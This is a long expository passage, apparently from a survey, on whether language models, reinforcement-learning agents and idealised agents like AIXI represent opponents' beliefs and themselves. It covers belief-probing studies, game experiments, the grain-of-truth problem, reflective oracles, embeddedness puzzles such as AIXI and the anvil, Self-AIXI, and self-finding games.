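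The table doesn't include false belief, and most of these tasks couldn't have produced a concept of it. The partners in the kitchen had no memory, so they couldn't keep outdated information. The dominant agent's beliefs never influenced anything. Oguntola and colleagues' agents did output beliefs, but only because the researchers supplied the correct answers during training.

Ostrow and colleagues' matching pennies experiment comes closest to testing whether a network represents another agent's false belief. Some of the unfamiliar opponents were simple learners that estimate how much reward each choice brings, and these estimates can be wrong. The network did well against them, but the researchers looked in its hidden state for the opponent's type, not for the opponent's current estimate. Someone could still look for that estimate, ideally just after the network has changed its own habits,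 when the estimate is out of date. If the hidden state tracked the outdated estimate separately from the network's real habits, it would contain something like a false belief attributed to another agent.

Nested beliefs, such as what an opponent expects the agent to do, are also missing. The opponents that looked for biases in the network's play kept a kind of model of it, but the best reply to them is to choose at random, which doesn't require representing what they expect. Mon-Williams and colleagues say they haven't studied representations of how others perceive the agent.

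The last gap is the concept of a particular individual. The kitchen agent's memory is reset every episode, and in the experiment where the partner changed, the first partner never came back. Ostrow and colleagues' classifier did recognise opponents that returned after 450 rounds against others, but the network never learns who it is playing, so it recognises only a way of playing. It cannot distinguish two opponents with the same strategy or recognise an old opponent who changes strategy. People keep track of someone who changes tactics, and they apply what they learned about that person in one activity to the next. To find out whether an agent trained by reward can do this, researchers would need partners that reappear in several games and that the agent can identify by something other than how they play.

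## Opponents and other minds in language-model agents

Most games in which agents learned from reward alone gave them no reason to represent false beliefs. Human writing describes such beliefs with phrases like "she thought" and "he didn't know", so language models can learn human terms for other minds before they play any game. A model that has learned these terms may still lack the concept of a false belief. To have the concept, it must track who believes what when beliefs differ from the facts, and use this when it acts, for instance against an opponent.

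Written tests alone don't settle how far language models' concepts of other minds match human ones. The models answer many false-belief questions correctly, but *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) cites 2023 work by Tomer Ullman as evidence that small changes to a scenario can alter their performance.

### Probing a story for beliefs

A probe for beliefs needs two labels for each story. In the Sally and Ann task, one label gives the marble's actual location and the other gives where Sally thinks it is. Sally has to be wrong in some of the stories, or a probe for her belief might be detecting the marble's actual location instead.

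*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) is an early study of how language models represent agents' beliefs. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues report in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) that Zhu's team could use simple probes to decode different agents' beliefs from the models' internal representations, and that editing these representations substantially changed the models' performance on theory-of-mind tasks. This suggests that the models use these representations, but it doesn't explain how a model works out which agent holds which belief.

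### How a network binds a belief to its owner

Prakash and colleagues traced that process in several open models, mainly Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In a typical story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee, and neither knows what the other did. The model should answer "coffee" when asked what Carla believes is in the cup, and "unknown" when asked what she believes is in the bottle.

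Like Leela's network, Llama is a transformer, but it keeps a separate set of activations for each fragment of text instead of each square. Prakash and colleagues propose that it finds the answer in four steps:

1. It tags each character, object and drink as the first or second of its kind. Bob, the bottle and beer are first, and Carla, the cup and coffee are second.
2. At the word "coffee", it stores Carla's tag and the cup's tag alongside the drink's own tag.
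3. When the question names Carla and the cup, their tags reach the last position in the text. Attention heads find the drink stored with matching tags and retrieve its tag, "second drink".
4. Later layers use this tag to find the second drink in the story and copy the word itself.

The researchers call steps 3 and 4 lookbacks. To test them, they wrote another story in which Carla and her cup come first and the drinks are new, so the answer to the same question is "tea", the first drink. They then copied the activations at the last position from this story into the original one. Copying them after layer 56 changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea". Copying them between layers 34 and 52 changed it to "beer", which is wrong in both stories. The activations in these earlier layers evidently held something like "the first drink", which is tea in the new story and beer in the original.

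Adding the sentence "Bob can observe Carla's actions" to a story should change Bob's belief about the cup from "unknown" to "coffee". Prakash and colleagues patched activations from a story with this sentence into one where Bob couldn't see Carla. Patching the sentence changed the model's answer at layers 10 to 23, and patching the question and answer positions changed it after layer 31. In the layers between, they had to patch both. They infer that a third lookback connects the sentence to the question in those layers, though they are less sure what information it retrieves.

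### A story with a false belief

The characters in these stories can be ignorant but not wrong, because each handles a different object. A false belief could arise if both handled the same one. Suppose Bob fills the bottle with beer and leaves, and Carla then empties it and fills it with coffee. If the network tags this story in the same way, it stores:

| At the word | Character | Object | Drink |
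|---|---|---|---|
| "beer" | first | first | first |
| "coffee" | second | first | second |

A question about what Bob believes the bottle contains matches the first row, which gives the correct answer, "beer". A network that stored only the object's tag would find two matches and couldn't distinguish Bob's belief from the facts.

If Bob watches Carla through the window, he should believe that the bottle contains coffee, but the first row still matches his name. The network would have to replace what he did earlier with what he saw. Prakash and colleagues never require this in their own stories, but they report that the mechanism generalises to BigToM, an existing set of richer stories.

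The experiment has other limits as a test of the human concept. The prompt tells the model that characters form beliefs only by acting or observing, so the model might be following a stated rule. The model could use the same tags to answer "What did Carla put in the cup?", which doesn't involve belief. Only the visibility step is specific to what someone could know. The researchers analysed stories that the model answered correctly, so the results explain its successes but don't show how often it succeeds.

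### What a model can infer about its opponent

A model playing a game has to infer what its opponent knows or intends. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) tested three open models (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B) on games with hidden information. They trained linear probes to read this information from the activations just before each model chose its move, and separately asked the model to state it in words.

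| Game | Hidden variable | More accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated game with two actions | How often the opponent plays each action | Probe |
| The same game, before the first round | The equilibrium, where neither player gains by changing strategy alone | Probe |
| Poker with three players and 20 cards | An opponent's secret card | Probe |
| The Chameleon, where one of four players doesn't know a secret word and has to bluff | Which player is bluffing | Probe |
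| The Chameleon | The secret word | Verbal answer |

The exception is probably due to the method. For the secret word, the researchers compared the activations with the model's own representations of the candidate words instead of training a probe.

The probes also had the advantage of learning from many labelled games, whereas the model had to answer without any. Some of the difference may therefore come from the probes having learned how to turn the information into a good estimate. A linear model trained on the actions and payoffs in the prompt came close to the probe for the opponent's action frequencies, but stayed near chance for the equilibrium and for which of two types the opponent was, so the probes weren't merely copying the input. The researchers' checks don't include an untrained network, which might also do some of the computation needed to get from the input to these estimates.

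Sobotka and colleagues repeated the tests on versions of Qwen3 that had no instruction training. The probes still outperformed the models' verbal answers in most cases. Training on text prediction seems to be enough to produce this information about opponents, and later training isn't the main reason models report it badly.

Probes identified an opponent's type less accurately when inferring it took more steps. When two types of opponent differed only in how often they played each action, probes of the larger models identified the type more than 75% of the time. Accuracy fell below 65%, compared with 50% for guessing, when each type had separate habits for red and blue rounds.

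It also deteriorated over time. Suppose one type plays action A with probability 0.28 and the other with probability 0.63. Each A should then raise the log-odds of the second type by

$$\log\frac{0.63}{0.28} \approx 0.81,$$

whether it comes in round 2 or round 12. Llama's decoded estimates moved by about the right amount in early rounds and by too little later. By round 10 of these games, the correlation between the models' actual and correct updates had fallen to less than half its initial value.

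### From a belief to a move

The models often failed to choose a good move even when their estimate of the opponent was accurate. In the two-action game, the three models would have earned more in about 95% of games by playing the best reply to their own decoded estimate of the opponent. Llama's play closed only 34.4% of the gap between random and optimal play, and acting on its decoded estimate would have closed 96.2% of the remainder.

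Not all of this is a failure to use beliefs about the opponent. The payoffs were random numbers between 0 and 10, so in about half of the games one action is better whatever the opponent does. The researchers' sample prompt happens to describe such a game:

| | Opponent plays A | Opponent plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Model plays A | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| Model plays B | 9.6 | 7.9 |

Even a player who can't predict the opponent should play B here. A model that plays A has failed to compare the payoffs, which is a more basic mistake than ignoring its opponent. Llama had a bias towards the letter A. It often gave the best action a probability above 0.9 when that action was called A, but a much lower one when it was called B. Swapping the order of the actions didn't remove the bias, which followed the letter.

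Steering tests more directly whether the models use the estimate. Pushing the activations towards a different opponent strategy moved the models' play in the expected direction in around 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. In poker, steering gpt-oss worked no better than chance. Writing the decoded estimate into the prompt changed the models' choices much more, but didn't consistently increase their payoffs. As with the key and the locked door on the text grid, text the model writes or receives influences its actions more reliably than the information researchers can decode from its activations.

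A model can also play well without representing the feature of its opponent that the researchers were looking for. In the hardest version of the two-type game, the types differed only in their payoffs, and the probes identified them least well. Yet Llama chose the best reply to the true type 94% of the time, more often than in the easier versions. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that it may have responded directly to the payoffs and the opponent's past actions.

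The gap is smaller in a newer model. GPT-5.4 mini would have gained by acting on its own stated beliefs in 8.5% of games with two actions and 28.1% of games with three.

### Winning without predicting

Xie and colleagues used opponents whose beliefs were known exactly to separate good play from good prediction. The game is a version of hide-and-seek with two places. The seeker wins a point if both players choose the same place, and the hider wins one if they don't. The simplest learning opponent estimates how often the model picks each place. More advanced ones treat the model as a learner and try to anticipate it. In every round, the simulator gives the probability that the opponent will pick each place and the opponent's belief about where the model will go, which can be wrong.

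The researchers first trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on recorded histories labelled with actions. Against one of the more advanced opponents, its average score over 50 rounds rose by 15.8 points to +2.3 as the seeker and by 13.2 points to −1.2 as the hider. A version that also learned to name the opponent's strategy improved in both roles, but its forecasts remained poor. Their mean squared error fell from 0.168 to 0.131, but always answering "50%" would have scored 0.052. Its reports of the opponent's beliefs were also less accurate than a constant 50%. These forecasts came from only six matches.

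An agent can play better and still forecast badly, because its choice of move depends only on which place the opponent is more likely to pick. If the opponent will pick the first place with probability 0.6, forecasts of 0.51 and 0.99 lead to the same move, though their squared errors are 0.008 and 0.152.

Training directly on the opponent's true probabilities worked much better, but mostly when the prompt described the opponent's type and settings. With that description, the error fell from 0.081 to 0.010. In a later set of matches, removing the description raised the error from 0.012 to 0.052. The researchers then continued training with the description missing from half of the examples. This reduced the error on prompts without the description by 32%, compared with an equal amount of training that always included it. Forecasts improved for the more advanced opponents but got worse for the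 simplest one.

Models trained by reward played in an even more specialised way. One model scored +38.3 as seeker against an opponent that repeats winning moves and switches after losing ones, but only +1.0 against the more advanced learner and −8.6 against GPT-5.4. Xie and colleagues have no matching scores from before this training, so we can't tell how much of the pattern it caused. A model that had learned to infer any opponent's strategy should have scored more evenly, though these opponents also differ in how predictable they are.

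GPT-5.4, a much more capable model, had similar difficulty inferring the opponent's belief from past rounds. Its error was 0.027, compared with 0.013 for always answering 50%. Asking it to report the belief before forecasting the opponent's action didn't reliably improve the forecast. But when the researchers supplied the true belief, GPT-5.4 chose the better action in 96.3% of 54 decisions, up from 66.7% when it relied on its own reported beliefs. True beliefs also led to better choices than shuffled ones, so the benefit depended on what the supplied beliefs said.

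Xie and colleagues point out that a simple rule could produce this result: an opponent who is hiding and expects the model to look in the first place will choose the second. However, a person would reason in much the same way, from what the opponent believes and wants to what it will do. The rule is at least a small part of theory of mind, even if it covers only this game.

The researchers acknowledge substantial limits. The study uses one game with two actions, where belief-based play and simpler rules often lead to the same choice. The model made its forecasts on recorded matches, so its own moves never affected what happened next. Several comparisons are small, and the researchers want to repeat the training from more starting points. They also caution that the simulator's beliefs are exact targets for these programs but have not been validated as human mental states.

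### Does knowing the opponent's rule help?

An agent can also represent its opponent outside its activations, by writing a program that imitates it. Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues (2026), in *RevengeBench*, tested this with 75 hidden programs for five games. A language model watched each program play, could design opponents to test it, and then wrote code to reproduce its moves. The score compares the smallest average difference from the target's moves, $D_{\min}$, with that of a simple starting program, $D_0$:

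$$\Delta = 1 - \frac{D_{\min}}{D_0}.$$

If the starting program differs from the target by 0.50 and the model's best attempt differs by 0.14, the model has closed 72% of the gap. Twelve models closed between 34% and 72% of the gap on average. In a snake game, GPT-5 inferred that its target ruled out unsafe moves, headed for the nearest food and preferred vertical moves when two were equally good. Designing test opponents helped mainly the stronger models, as the weaker ones often submitted tests that did almost nothing.

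In a separate tournament, five models wrote programs to beat 20 of these targets. Every model won least often when it had only the rules of the game, more often with the imperfect reconstruction, and most often with the target's real code. So knowing an opponent's decision rule helps, even when the knowledge is incomplete. The three conditions can't rule out that some of the benefit came simply from seeing a competent program for the game.

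Rahmani and colleagues also found that models gained most where they had done worst without help. This is partly an artifact of the measure, because a model that already wins 90% of its games can gain at most 10 percentage points, and an unluckily low score without help makes the gain look larger. The targets never learn, hide their strategy or react to being tested, so a model can describe them completely without attributing beliefs to them.

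### Human concepts or patterns from text?

The best evidence for a human-like concept is the way Llama ties information to a particular character and updates it when that character can see more. The "beer" result would be hard to explain by word association alone. Further evidence is that GPT-5.4 combined the opponent's true belief with the opponent's role to choose a better move. Probes also recovered information about opponents from models trained only to predict text.

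The evidence that the models rely on fragile patterns comes mainly from play. Their estimates became less responsive to evidence, a letter could matter more than a payoff, and training that improved a model's score left its forecasts worse than a constant guess. GPT-5.4 did badly when it had to infer the opponent's beliefs itself. Even in the stories, the prompt supplied the rule for when a character forms a belief.

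The results suggest that these models have part of the human concept of other agents. They can use a person's belief when the text states it or states what the person saw, but they are unreliable at inferring beliefs from behaviour. By contrast, the recurrent network that played matching pennies recognised strategies from play, but there was no evidence that it represented beliefs. People can recognise strategies and represent beliefs, but neither of the game studies tested people on the same tasks, so we don't know how well they would have done.

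Reasoning in writing may help a model connect the two abilities. In Sobotka and colleagues' tests, models that reasoned before answering reported more accurate beliefs and mostly lost the letter bias, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote down its beliefs about the opponent's strategy as it reasoned. Once the estimate is in the text, the model can use it as it would a belief supplied by someone else. The estimate still has to be right, though, and GPT-5.4's reports of the opponent's beliefs were less accurate than always answering 50%, even though it reasoned before answering.

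## What an ideal reward-maximiser can represent about rivals and itself

A trained agent may lack a concept of its rival because its network was too small or its training too short. Theorists can set these limits aside by asking what an agent with unlimited computing power would represent. Their standard example is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) describes AIXI as a gold standard that practical programs should aim at. No computer can run AIXI, but it is defined exactly, so we can check whether the definition includes a rival or the agent itself.

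### How AIXI chooses

AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could produce. It gives more weight to environments with shorter programs, lowers the weight of those that predict its observations badly, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

Let $e_t$ be the observation and reward that arrive together at step $t$, and let $\nu$ be one possible environment. The weighted mixture of all environments is

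$$\xi(e_{1:m} \,\|\, a_{1:m}) = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\, \nu(e_{1:m} \,\|\, a_{1:m}),$$

where $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for $\nu$, and the last term is the probability that $\nu$ produces those observations and rewards if the agent takes actions $a_1$ to $a_m$. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight. AIXI's choice at step $t$ is

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{e_t} \max_{a_{t+1}} \sum_{e_{t+1}} \dots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} (r_t + \dots + r_m)\, \xi(e_{1:m} \,\|\, a_{1:m}).$$

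The formula alternates between sums, which average over what the environment might do next, and maximums, which give the value if the agent then takes the best available action.

Suppose AIXI plays matching pennies for 1 point per match and considers only three opponents, who all open with heads. One always plays heads, one alternates, and one copies the agent's previous choice. Their programs are 3, 4 and 5 bits long (real ones would be longer), so their weights are 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32. If AIXI plays heads and the opponent's first two choices are both heads, the alternator is ruled out, and the other two have probabilities of 80% and 20%. AIXI can now win every round by playing heads. Both remaining opponents will then keep playing heads, so these probabilities will never change.

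A trained agent would get no extra reward for distinguishing these two opponents, but AIXI distinguishes them because its mixture included both from the start.

But the formula has no term for an opponent. The symbol $\nu$ covers everything outside the agent, including the rules, the pennies and the other player. Like the trained agent, the formula does not distinguish a player from a coin with the same odds of heads, since both are the same $\nu$. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) defines each player's environment as the game combined with everyone else's strategies. In its most general setting, players start out unaware that they have any opponents.

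The shortest program for an environment might well simulate a rival with plans and false beliefs, and AIXI would then rely on that simulation. But the theory doesn't require any part of the program to be identifiable as the rival. Researchers have decoded opponents' strategies from trained networks, but we can't tell from AIXI's definition whether its programs would contain anything similar.

### The grain-of-truth problem

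A Bayesian agent can only choose among the hypotheses it starts with. The agent in the earlier matching-pennies example considered two kinds of opponent, who played heads either 70% or 30% of the time. Suppose it meets one who alternates, starting with heads. After each heads, the agent expects another and plays heads, but the opponent plays tails. After each tails, the agent has seen equal numbers of heads and tails, so it can only guess. It will never learn the pattern, because Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by how well it predicted the opponent's plays, and the prior probability of "alternates" was zero.

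The game theorists Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993 that Bayesian players in a repeated game will learn to predict each other and approach an equilibrium if each gives positive probability to what the others actually do. They called this condition a grain of truth. AIXI meets it against any opponent that a program can compute.

A program can approximate every environment in AIXI's mixture by raising its probability estimates step by step, but no program can do this for AIXI's own choices. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that AIXI's guarantee of predicting well therefore doesn't hold when two AIXIs play each other, though they might still predict each other well.

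If player 1's best strategy is missing from player 2's hypotheses, adding it doesn't obviously help. The addition changes player 2's beliefs, and so perhaps player 2's best strategy, which may now be missing from player 1's hypotheses. Wyeth and colleagues compare this regress to a scene in *The Princess Bride*, where Vizzini tries to work out which of two cups is poisoned by reasoning about what his opponent expects him to think.

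Considering only a small set of strategies can avoid the regress. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose the game is repeated, and each player believes the other will cooperate until some unknown round, or until someone defects, and then defect forever. The best reply is to cooperate until the other seems likely to stop, then defect forever. That reply is also in the set, so the players' beliefs about each other can be correct. But the set leaves out almost all the strategies a real opponent might use.

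### Reflective oracles

The general solution uses a reflective oracle. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that themselves consult it, such as whether program $T$ outputs "heads" with probability greater than $p$.

A reflective oracle avoids contradiction because it may answer at random when the probability it is asked about is exactly $p$. A program could ask the oracle whether the program itself is more likely to output heads than tails, and then do the opposite. Either definite answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers "yes" half the time, the program outputs heads half the time, so the probability is exactly one half and the random answer is allowed.

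With such an oracle, a program can compute the best reply to opponents who use the same oracle. The set of strategies that such programs can compute therefore contains the best replies to its own members, even when a player is uncertain which member it faces. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) developed this idea. Wyeth and colleagues extend that paper. They say that it didn't fully prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supply one.

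Wyeth and colleagues show that Bayesian players who know the game will approach an equilibrium. In matching pennies, for example, players who care mostly about the next round eventually choose heads about half the time. Players who don't know the game may think exploration too dangerous, so Wyeth and colleagues have them use Thompson sampling. Each player picks a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts for a while as if it were true.

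The solution depends on strong assumptions. A player who maximises reward will choose at random only if heads and tails are worth exactly the same. Wyeth and colleagues argue that the oracle influences the players' beliefs enough to make the two values equal. An earlier impossibility result relied on adding tiny random amounts to the payoffs, which would break the tie. The solution from Wyeth and colleagues excludes such payoffs, because almost all of them are numbers that no program can compute.

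The players must also share one oracle. A program can approximate some reflective oracles by making guesses that eventually become right, though nobody can tell when. But many different reflective oracles exist, and Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify assuming that all players use the same one. They speculate that this assumption might be reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind.

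Even with these assumptions, the theorems only ensure that the players predict behaviour. Meulemans and colleagues call consistent mutual prediction "infinite-order theory of mind", but an agent could achieve it without representing its rival's beliefs separately from its rival's behaviour. When the game is unknown, the agent needn't even represent the rival separately from the rest of the environment.

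### The anvil

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to someone playing a video game. The player sees the screen and presses buttons, but nothing in the game can change how the player thinks.

Suppose AIXI controls a robot, and an anvil hangs from a rope above the computer that makes its decisions. A person in that position would keep away from the rope, but AIXI might cut it to see what happened, because it can't consider the hypothesis "I am that computer". Its hypotheses are programs that receive its actions as input, so none of them can explain those actions as the output of a machine in the world. They also describe only computable worlds, which can't contain a computer running AIXI. Any real machine would run only an approximation of AIXI, but the approximation could have the same limitation.

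Defenders of AIXI reply that suitable training would teach it to protect its hardware. AIXI can represent a black screen and no reward following a falling anvil, because that is an ordinary prediction about observations. Trainers could drop small weights on the computer's case, lower the reward each time, and let AIXI watch anvils crush other machines. The simplest explanation might then be that damage to that computer reduces reward, in which case AIXI would protect it.

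*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) gives a similar reply to an example from Nate Soares. In the example, an agent can break into a box of prizes only by doing a very long calculation, but the box destroys the prizes if it detects too much heat from the agent. Soares argued that AIXI could never consider that thinking longer might heat it up. Wyeth answers that an approximation of AIXI with some experience of such situations would predict the heat.

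The counter-reply is that training works only for dangers that have milder versions to learn from. A small weight is a mild version of an anvil, but a fault that does nothing until it wipes the computer's memory has none. People who know that their thinking depends on their brains can infer that an unfamiliar poison would be dangerous. AIXI cannot make a similar inference because it does not know what its thinking depends on.

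Damage can also affect decisions while leaving observations and rewards intact. Wyeth describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its computer and makes it misbehave. Suppose that doing the job in such a room earns 10 points, misbehaving there loses 10, staying out earns nothing, and the radiation makes the robot misbehave 60% of the time. The true value of going in is

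$$0.4 \times 10 - 0.6 \times 10 = -2,$$

but AIXI's calculation gives 10, because it assumes that it will take the best action once inside. Bad experiences don't correct this. AIXI's record shows that misbehaving in the room led to losses, which it already expected. It makes no predictions about its own actions, so it can't learn that it usually misbehaves there. It will keep going back, planning to behave properly this time.

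### Missing probability as death

AIXI's mathematics contains something that resembles a representation of death. Since a program can stop producing output, the probabilities of the possible next observations may add up to less than 1. If a program gives one observation a probability of 0.5 and the only other one 0.4, then 0.1 is missing. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes earlier work that interpreted the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying, and showed that this is equivalent to the chance of entering a state with zero reward and no way out.

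On this interpretation, whether the agent avoids death depends on where zero lies on the reward scale. If each step's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, earning 1 point per step forever is worth 10, and death is worth 0. Subtracting 2 from every reward makes living worth −10 while death is still worth 0, so the agent would seek death. For an agent that can't die, subtracting the same amount from every reward would make no difference to its choices.

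The agent's estimate of its chance of dying also falls as long as it survives. Suppose it gives equal probability to a safe world and to one that kills it with probability 0.1 at each step. After 20 steps, the dangerous world's probability has dropped to

$$\frac{0.9^{20}}{1 + 0.9^{20}} \approx 0.11,$$

and the estimated risk per step has fallen from 5% to about 1.1%. This is sound reasoning about a constant risk. But a world where the anvil falls at step 1,000 predicts survival until then just as well as a safe world does. Surviving 999 steps is no evidence against it.

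Missing probability represents only the end of the agent's stream of observations and doesn't link that ending to the destruction of a computer. AIXI could equally represent a crushed computer as a screen that stays black for ever. An agent could therefore assign a probability to its own death without any concept of what could die.

### Predicting one's own actions

Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, defined a version of AIXI that predicts what it will do instead of planning it. Self-AIXI has a second mixture, $\zeta$, over the policies it might be following, which it updates from the record of its own actions. It then chooses

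$$a_t = \arg\max_a Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h_{<t}, a),$$

the action with the highest expected reward after the history $h_{<t}$ if all its later actions follow $\zeta$'s predictions. AIXI's formula takes a maximum at every future step. Self-AIXI's takes one maximum, now, and then averages over its own future actions just as it averages over the environment's.

This solves the radiation problem, as long as the record shows what the robot actually did. After enough visits, $\zeta$ will predict misbehaviour 60% of the time, the calculated value of entering will be −2, and the robot will stay out.

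Catt and colleagues instead wanted a theory of why it works to train a network on the results of its own search, as AlphaZero's designers did. In their small experiments, an approximation of Self-AIXI outperformed an approximation of AIXI in three environments and matched it in two.

Self-prediction has a drawback, which Wyeth illustrates with an agent on an island. The agent wants to reach the next island and swims very well, but once in the water it could choose to sink. Suppose arriving is worth 10, staying put 6 and drowning 0. AIXI assumes it will choose to swim, so it jumps in. If Self-AIXI gives itself only a 50% chance of swimming, jumping in has an expected value of 5, so it stays put and never finds out that it would have swum.

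Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI eventually does as well as AIXI, but only under an assumption that Wyeth says more or less assumes the conclusion. Catt and colleagues conjectured that the assumption would hold except in exotic cases, but Meulemans and colleagues disproved this. They constructed a computable environment in which Self-AIXI, given a suitable measure of program simplicity, never learns to choose as well as a full planner. The same problem affects any agent that plans a fixed number of steps ahead.

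*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) proposes that the agent act at random with some small probability, and offers a proof of near-optimal behaviour in the long run without the disputed assumption. On the island, the agent would eventually jump by accident. But if it chooses randomly between two actions 10% of the time, it will also sink by accident one time in twenty. Such theorems usually compare an agent with the best it could do from the situation it has reached, so a drowned agent can still count as near-optimal because it has no better option left.

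Self-AIXI also faces a grain-of-truth problem with itself. It is guaranteed to learn to predict its own behaviour only if its policy has nonzero probability in $\zeta$. Catt and colleagues assumed this without giving an example where it holds, and Wyeth and colleagues show that reflective oracles provide one. An ideal agent is too complex to be one of its own hypotheses, so it has trouble representing both itself and an equal rival. A shared oracle is easier to justify for self-prediction than for predicting rivals, because a single agent can use the same oracle for its beliefs about itself and about the world.

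### An agent inside its own model

Self-AIXI still keeps its beliefs about itself apart from its beliefs about the environment. An alternative is to predict actions and observations as a single sequence. Wyeth and Hutter tried this with AIXI's usual kind of hypotheses and found that the predictions could fail even in a world where the reward simply repeats the agent's last action. The failure requires a very unusual, uncomputable sequence of actions, and they don't know whether the agent would ever choose one.

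Meulemans and colleagues avoid this with hypotheses that include the agent. Each hypothesis is a "universe", a program that produces both the agent's actions and everything it observes. They use either reflective oracles or a universal predictor they introduce, which can make predictions about programs that use it.

In such a model, an agent's own actions can be evidence about other agents. For example, an agent might play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets a reward of 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. The agent assigns 60% probability to a universe where the other player is its exact copy and 40% to one where the other player chooses by tossing a coin. Before choosing, it thinks it is equally likely to cooperate or defect in either universe.

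| Agent's choice | Against a copy | Against a coin-tosser | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Defect | 1 | 3 | 1.8 |

The agent cooperates because it follows evidential decision theory, which means it takes the action that would be the best news about its situation. Causal decision theory counts only what the action brings about. A causal reasoner would defect, because its choice doesn't cause the other player's and defecting gives a higher reward whatever the other player does. Philosophers still dispute which theory is right, and Meulemans and colleagues chose the evidential one partly because it leads to cooperation.

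The agent doesn't need to be told that others may resemble it, because its prior gives simpler universes more weight. If its own program takes 100 bits and an unrelated rival's takes another 100, a universe containing both needs about 200 bits. A universe that runs the agent's program twice might need only 110, which would give it $2^{90}$ times the weight. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a simplicity-based prior always links beliefs about the agent to beliefs about its environment in some way. People also use themselves as a model of others, so the ideal agent shares a feature of human social reasoning that AIXI lacks.

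### Is self-prediction a concept of self?

Self-AIXI's model of its own actions passes some of the tests for a concept. The model is explicit in the agent's definition, so no probe is needed to find it, and changing it changes what the agent does. In the radiation example, the model also gives the agent one part of the human self-concept, an estimate of what the agent can do.

But the same mathematics could predict anyone's actions, and if $\zeta$ learned from another robot's record, it would be a model of that robot. The predictions from $\zeta$ are about Self-AIXI only because the formula uses them as the agent's own later choices. The agent doesn't have to connect them with any object in the world, so it could predict its own behaviour perfectly without knowing that the computer under the anvil is the one running it.

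Self-AIXI also can't distinguish its decisions from what its body does. A person whose hand jerked in the radiation room would feel that the movement wasn't theirs, because they didn't intend it. Self-AIXI learns only that such actions tend to occur there. "Hardened" AIXI, another variant Wyeth describes, recomputes its past decisions at each step and can attribute any difference between those decisions and its body's actions to outside interference. This is closer to the human sense of agency, although hardened AIXI plans its future actions instead of predicting them.

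The agents that Meulemans and colleagues describe could consider the hypothesis that AIXI couldn't, a universe in which a particular computer under an anvil outputs the agent's actions. But the theory doesn't require this hypothesis. A universe only has to give the right probabilities for actions and observations, and its program needn't have a separate part for the agent, just as AIXI's programs needn't have one for the rival. An agent that predicts itself perfectly could therefore still fail the kind of test used on trained agents, where they have to identify their own body among the objects in a scene.

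## Self-representation in reinforcement-learning agents

A person who starts a video game and sees four identical figures will usually press a key or two to find out which one they control. In *Self-orienting in human and machine learning*, De Freitas, Uğuralp and colleagues (2023) tested humans and algorithms on several simple "self-finding" games, in which players could do well only if they identified themselves among a set of candidates. The 124 human players were nearly optimal. Well-known deep reinforcement-learning algorithms were far from optimal, although they excel at much more complex video games.

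The games test a proposal about what a minimal self would be for a machine. The machine would need to represent its body at a particular time and place and recognise that body as the one taking the actions. The study's earlier version, *What Would It Mean for a Machine to Have a Self?* (2022), describes this recognition as a tag. An agent could know where all four figures are and still lack the tag, like someone with an accurate map that has no "you are here" marker.

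### How quickly a player can find itself

A simplified version on the grid shows what a perfect player could achieve. Four squares look the same. One obeys the player, and each of the others moves in a random direction at every step. Any other square matches a command by luck a quarter of the time, so it matches $n$ commands in a row with probability $q = (1/4)^n$. If the player picks at random among the squares that have matched every command so far, the chance of picking the right one is

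$$\frac{1-(1-q)^4}{4q}.$$

| Commands given | Chance of picking the right square |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25% |
| 1 | 68% |
| 2 | 91% |
| 3 | 98% |

Scrambled controls delay the player only slightly. If "left" might now move the square up, the player can press the same key repeatedly and look for the square that always moves in the same direction. The first press gives the player no information, so the player reaches each figure in the table one press later. Switching control to a different square mid-game causes more difficulty because the old evidence becomes misleading. The player has to notice that the familiar square no longer responds to the keys, then start again.

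An agent in a fixed setting never has to work out which square it controls. If its square starts in the top-left corner in every training game, the agent can learn to move the square from there to the food. It collects all the points, so we can't tell from its score that it has learned about a particular square rather than about itself. The same is true of an agent whose square is always green. As with the food that was always in the corner, training never included a game in which the agent's own square lacked the usual position or color.

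If the square an agent controls changes from game to game, its fixed weights can't store which square that is. The agent has to work it out in each game by comparing the previous picture, its last command and the current picture. An agent that has no memory, or doesn't receive its last command, can't make this comparison however long it trains. An agent could therefore fail to find its own square because its designers didn't give it the command or the memory, and its failure would be weak evidence that a better-equipped agent couldn't learn to.

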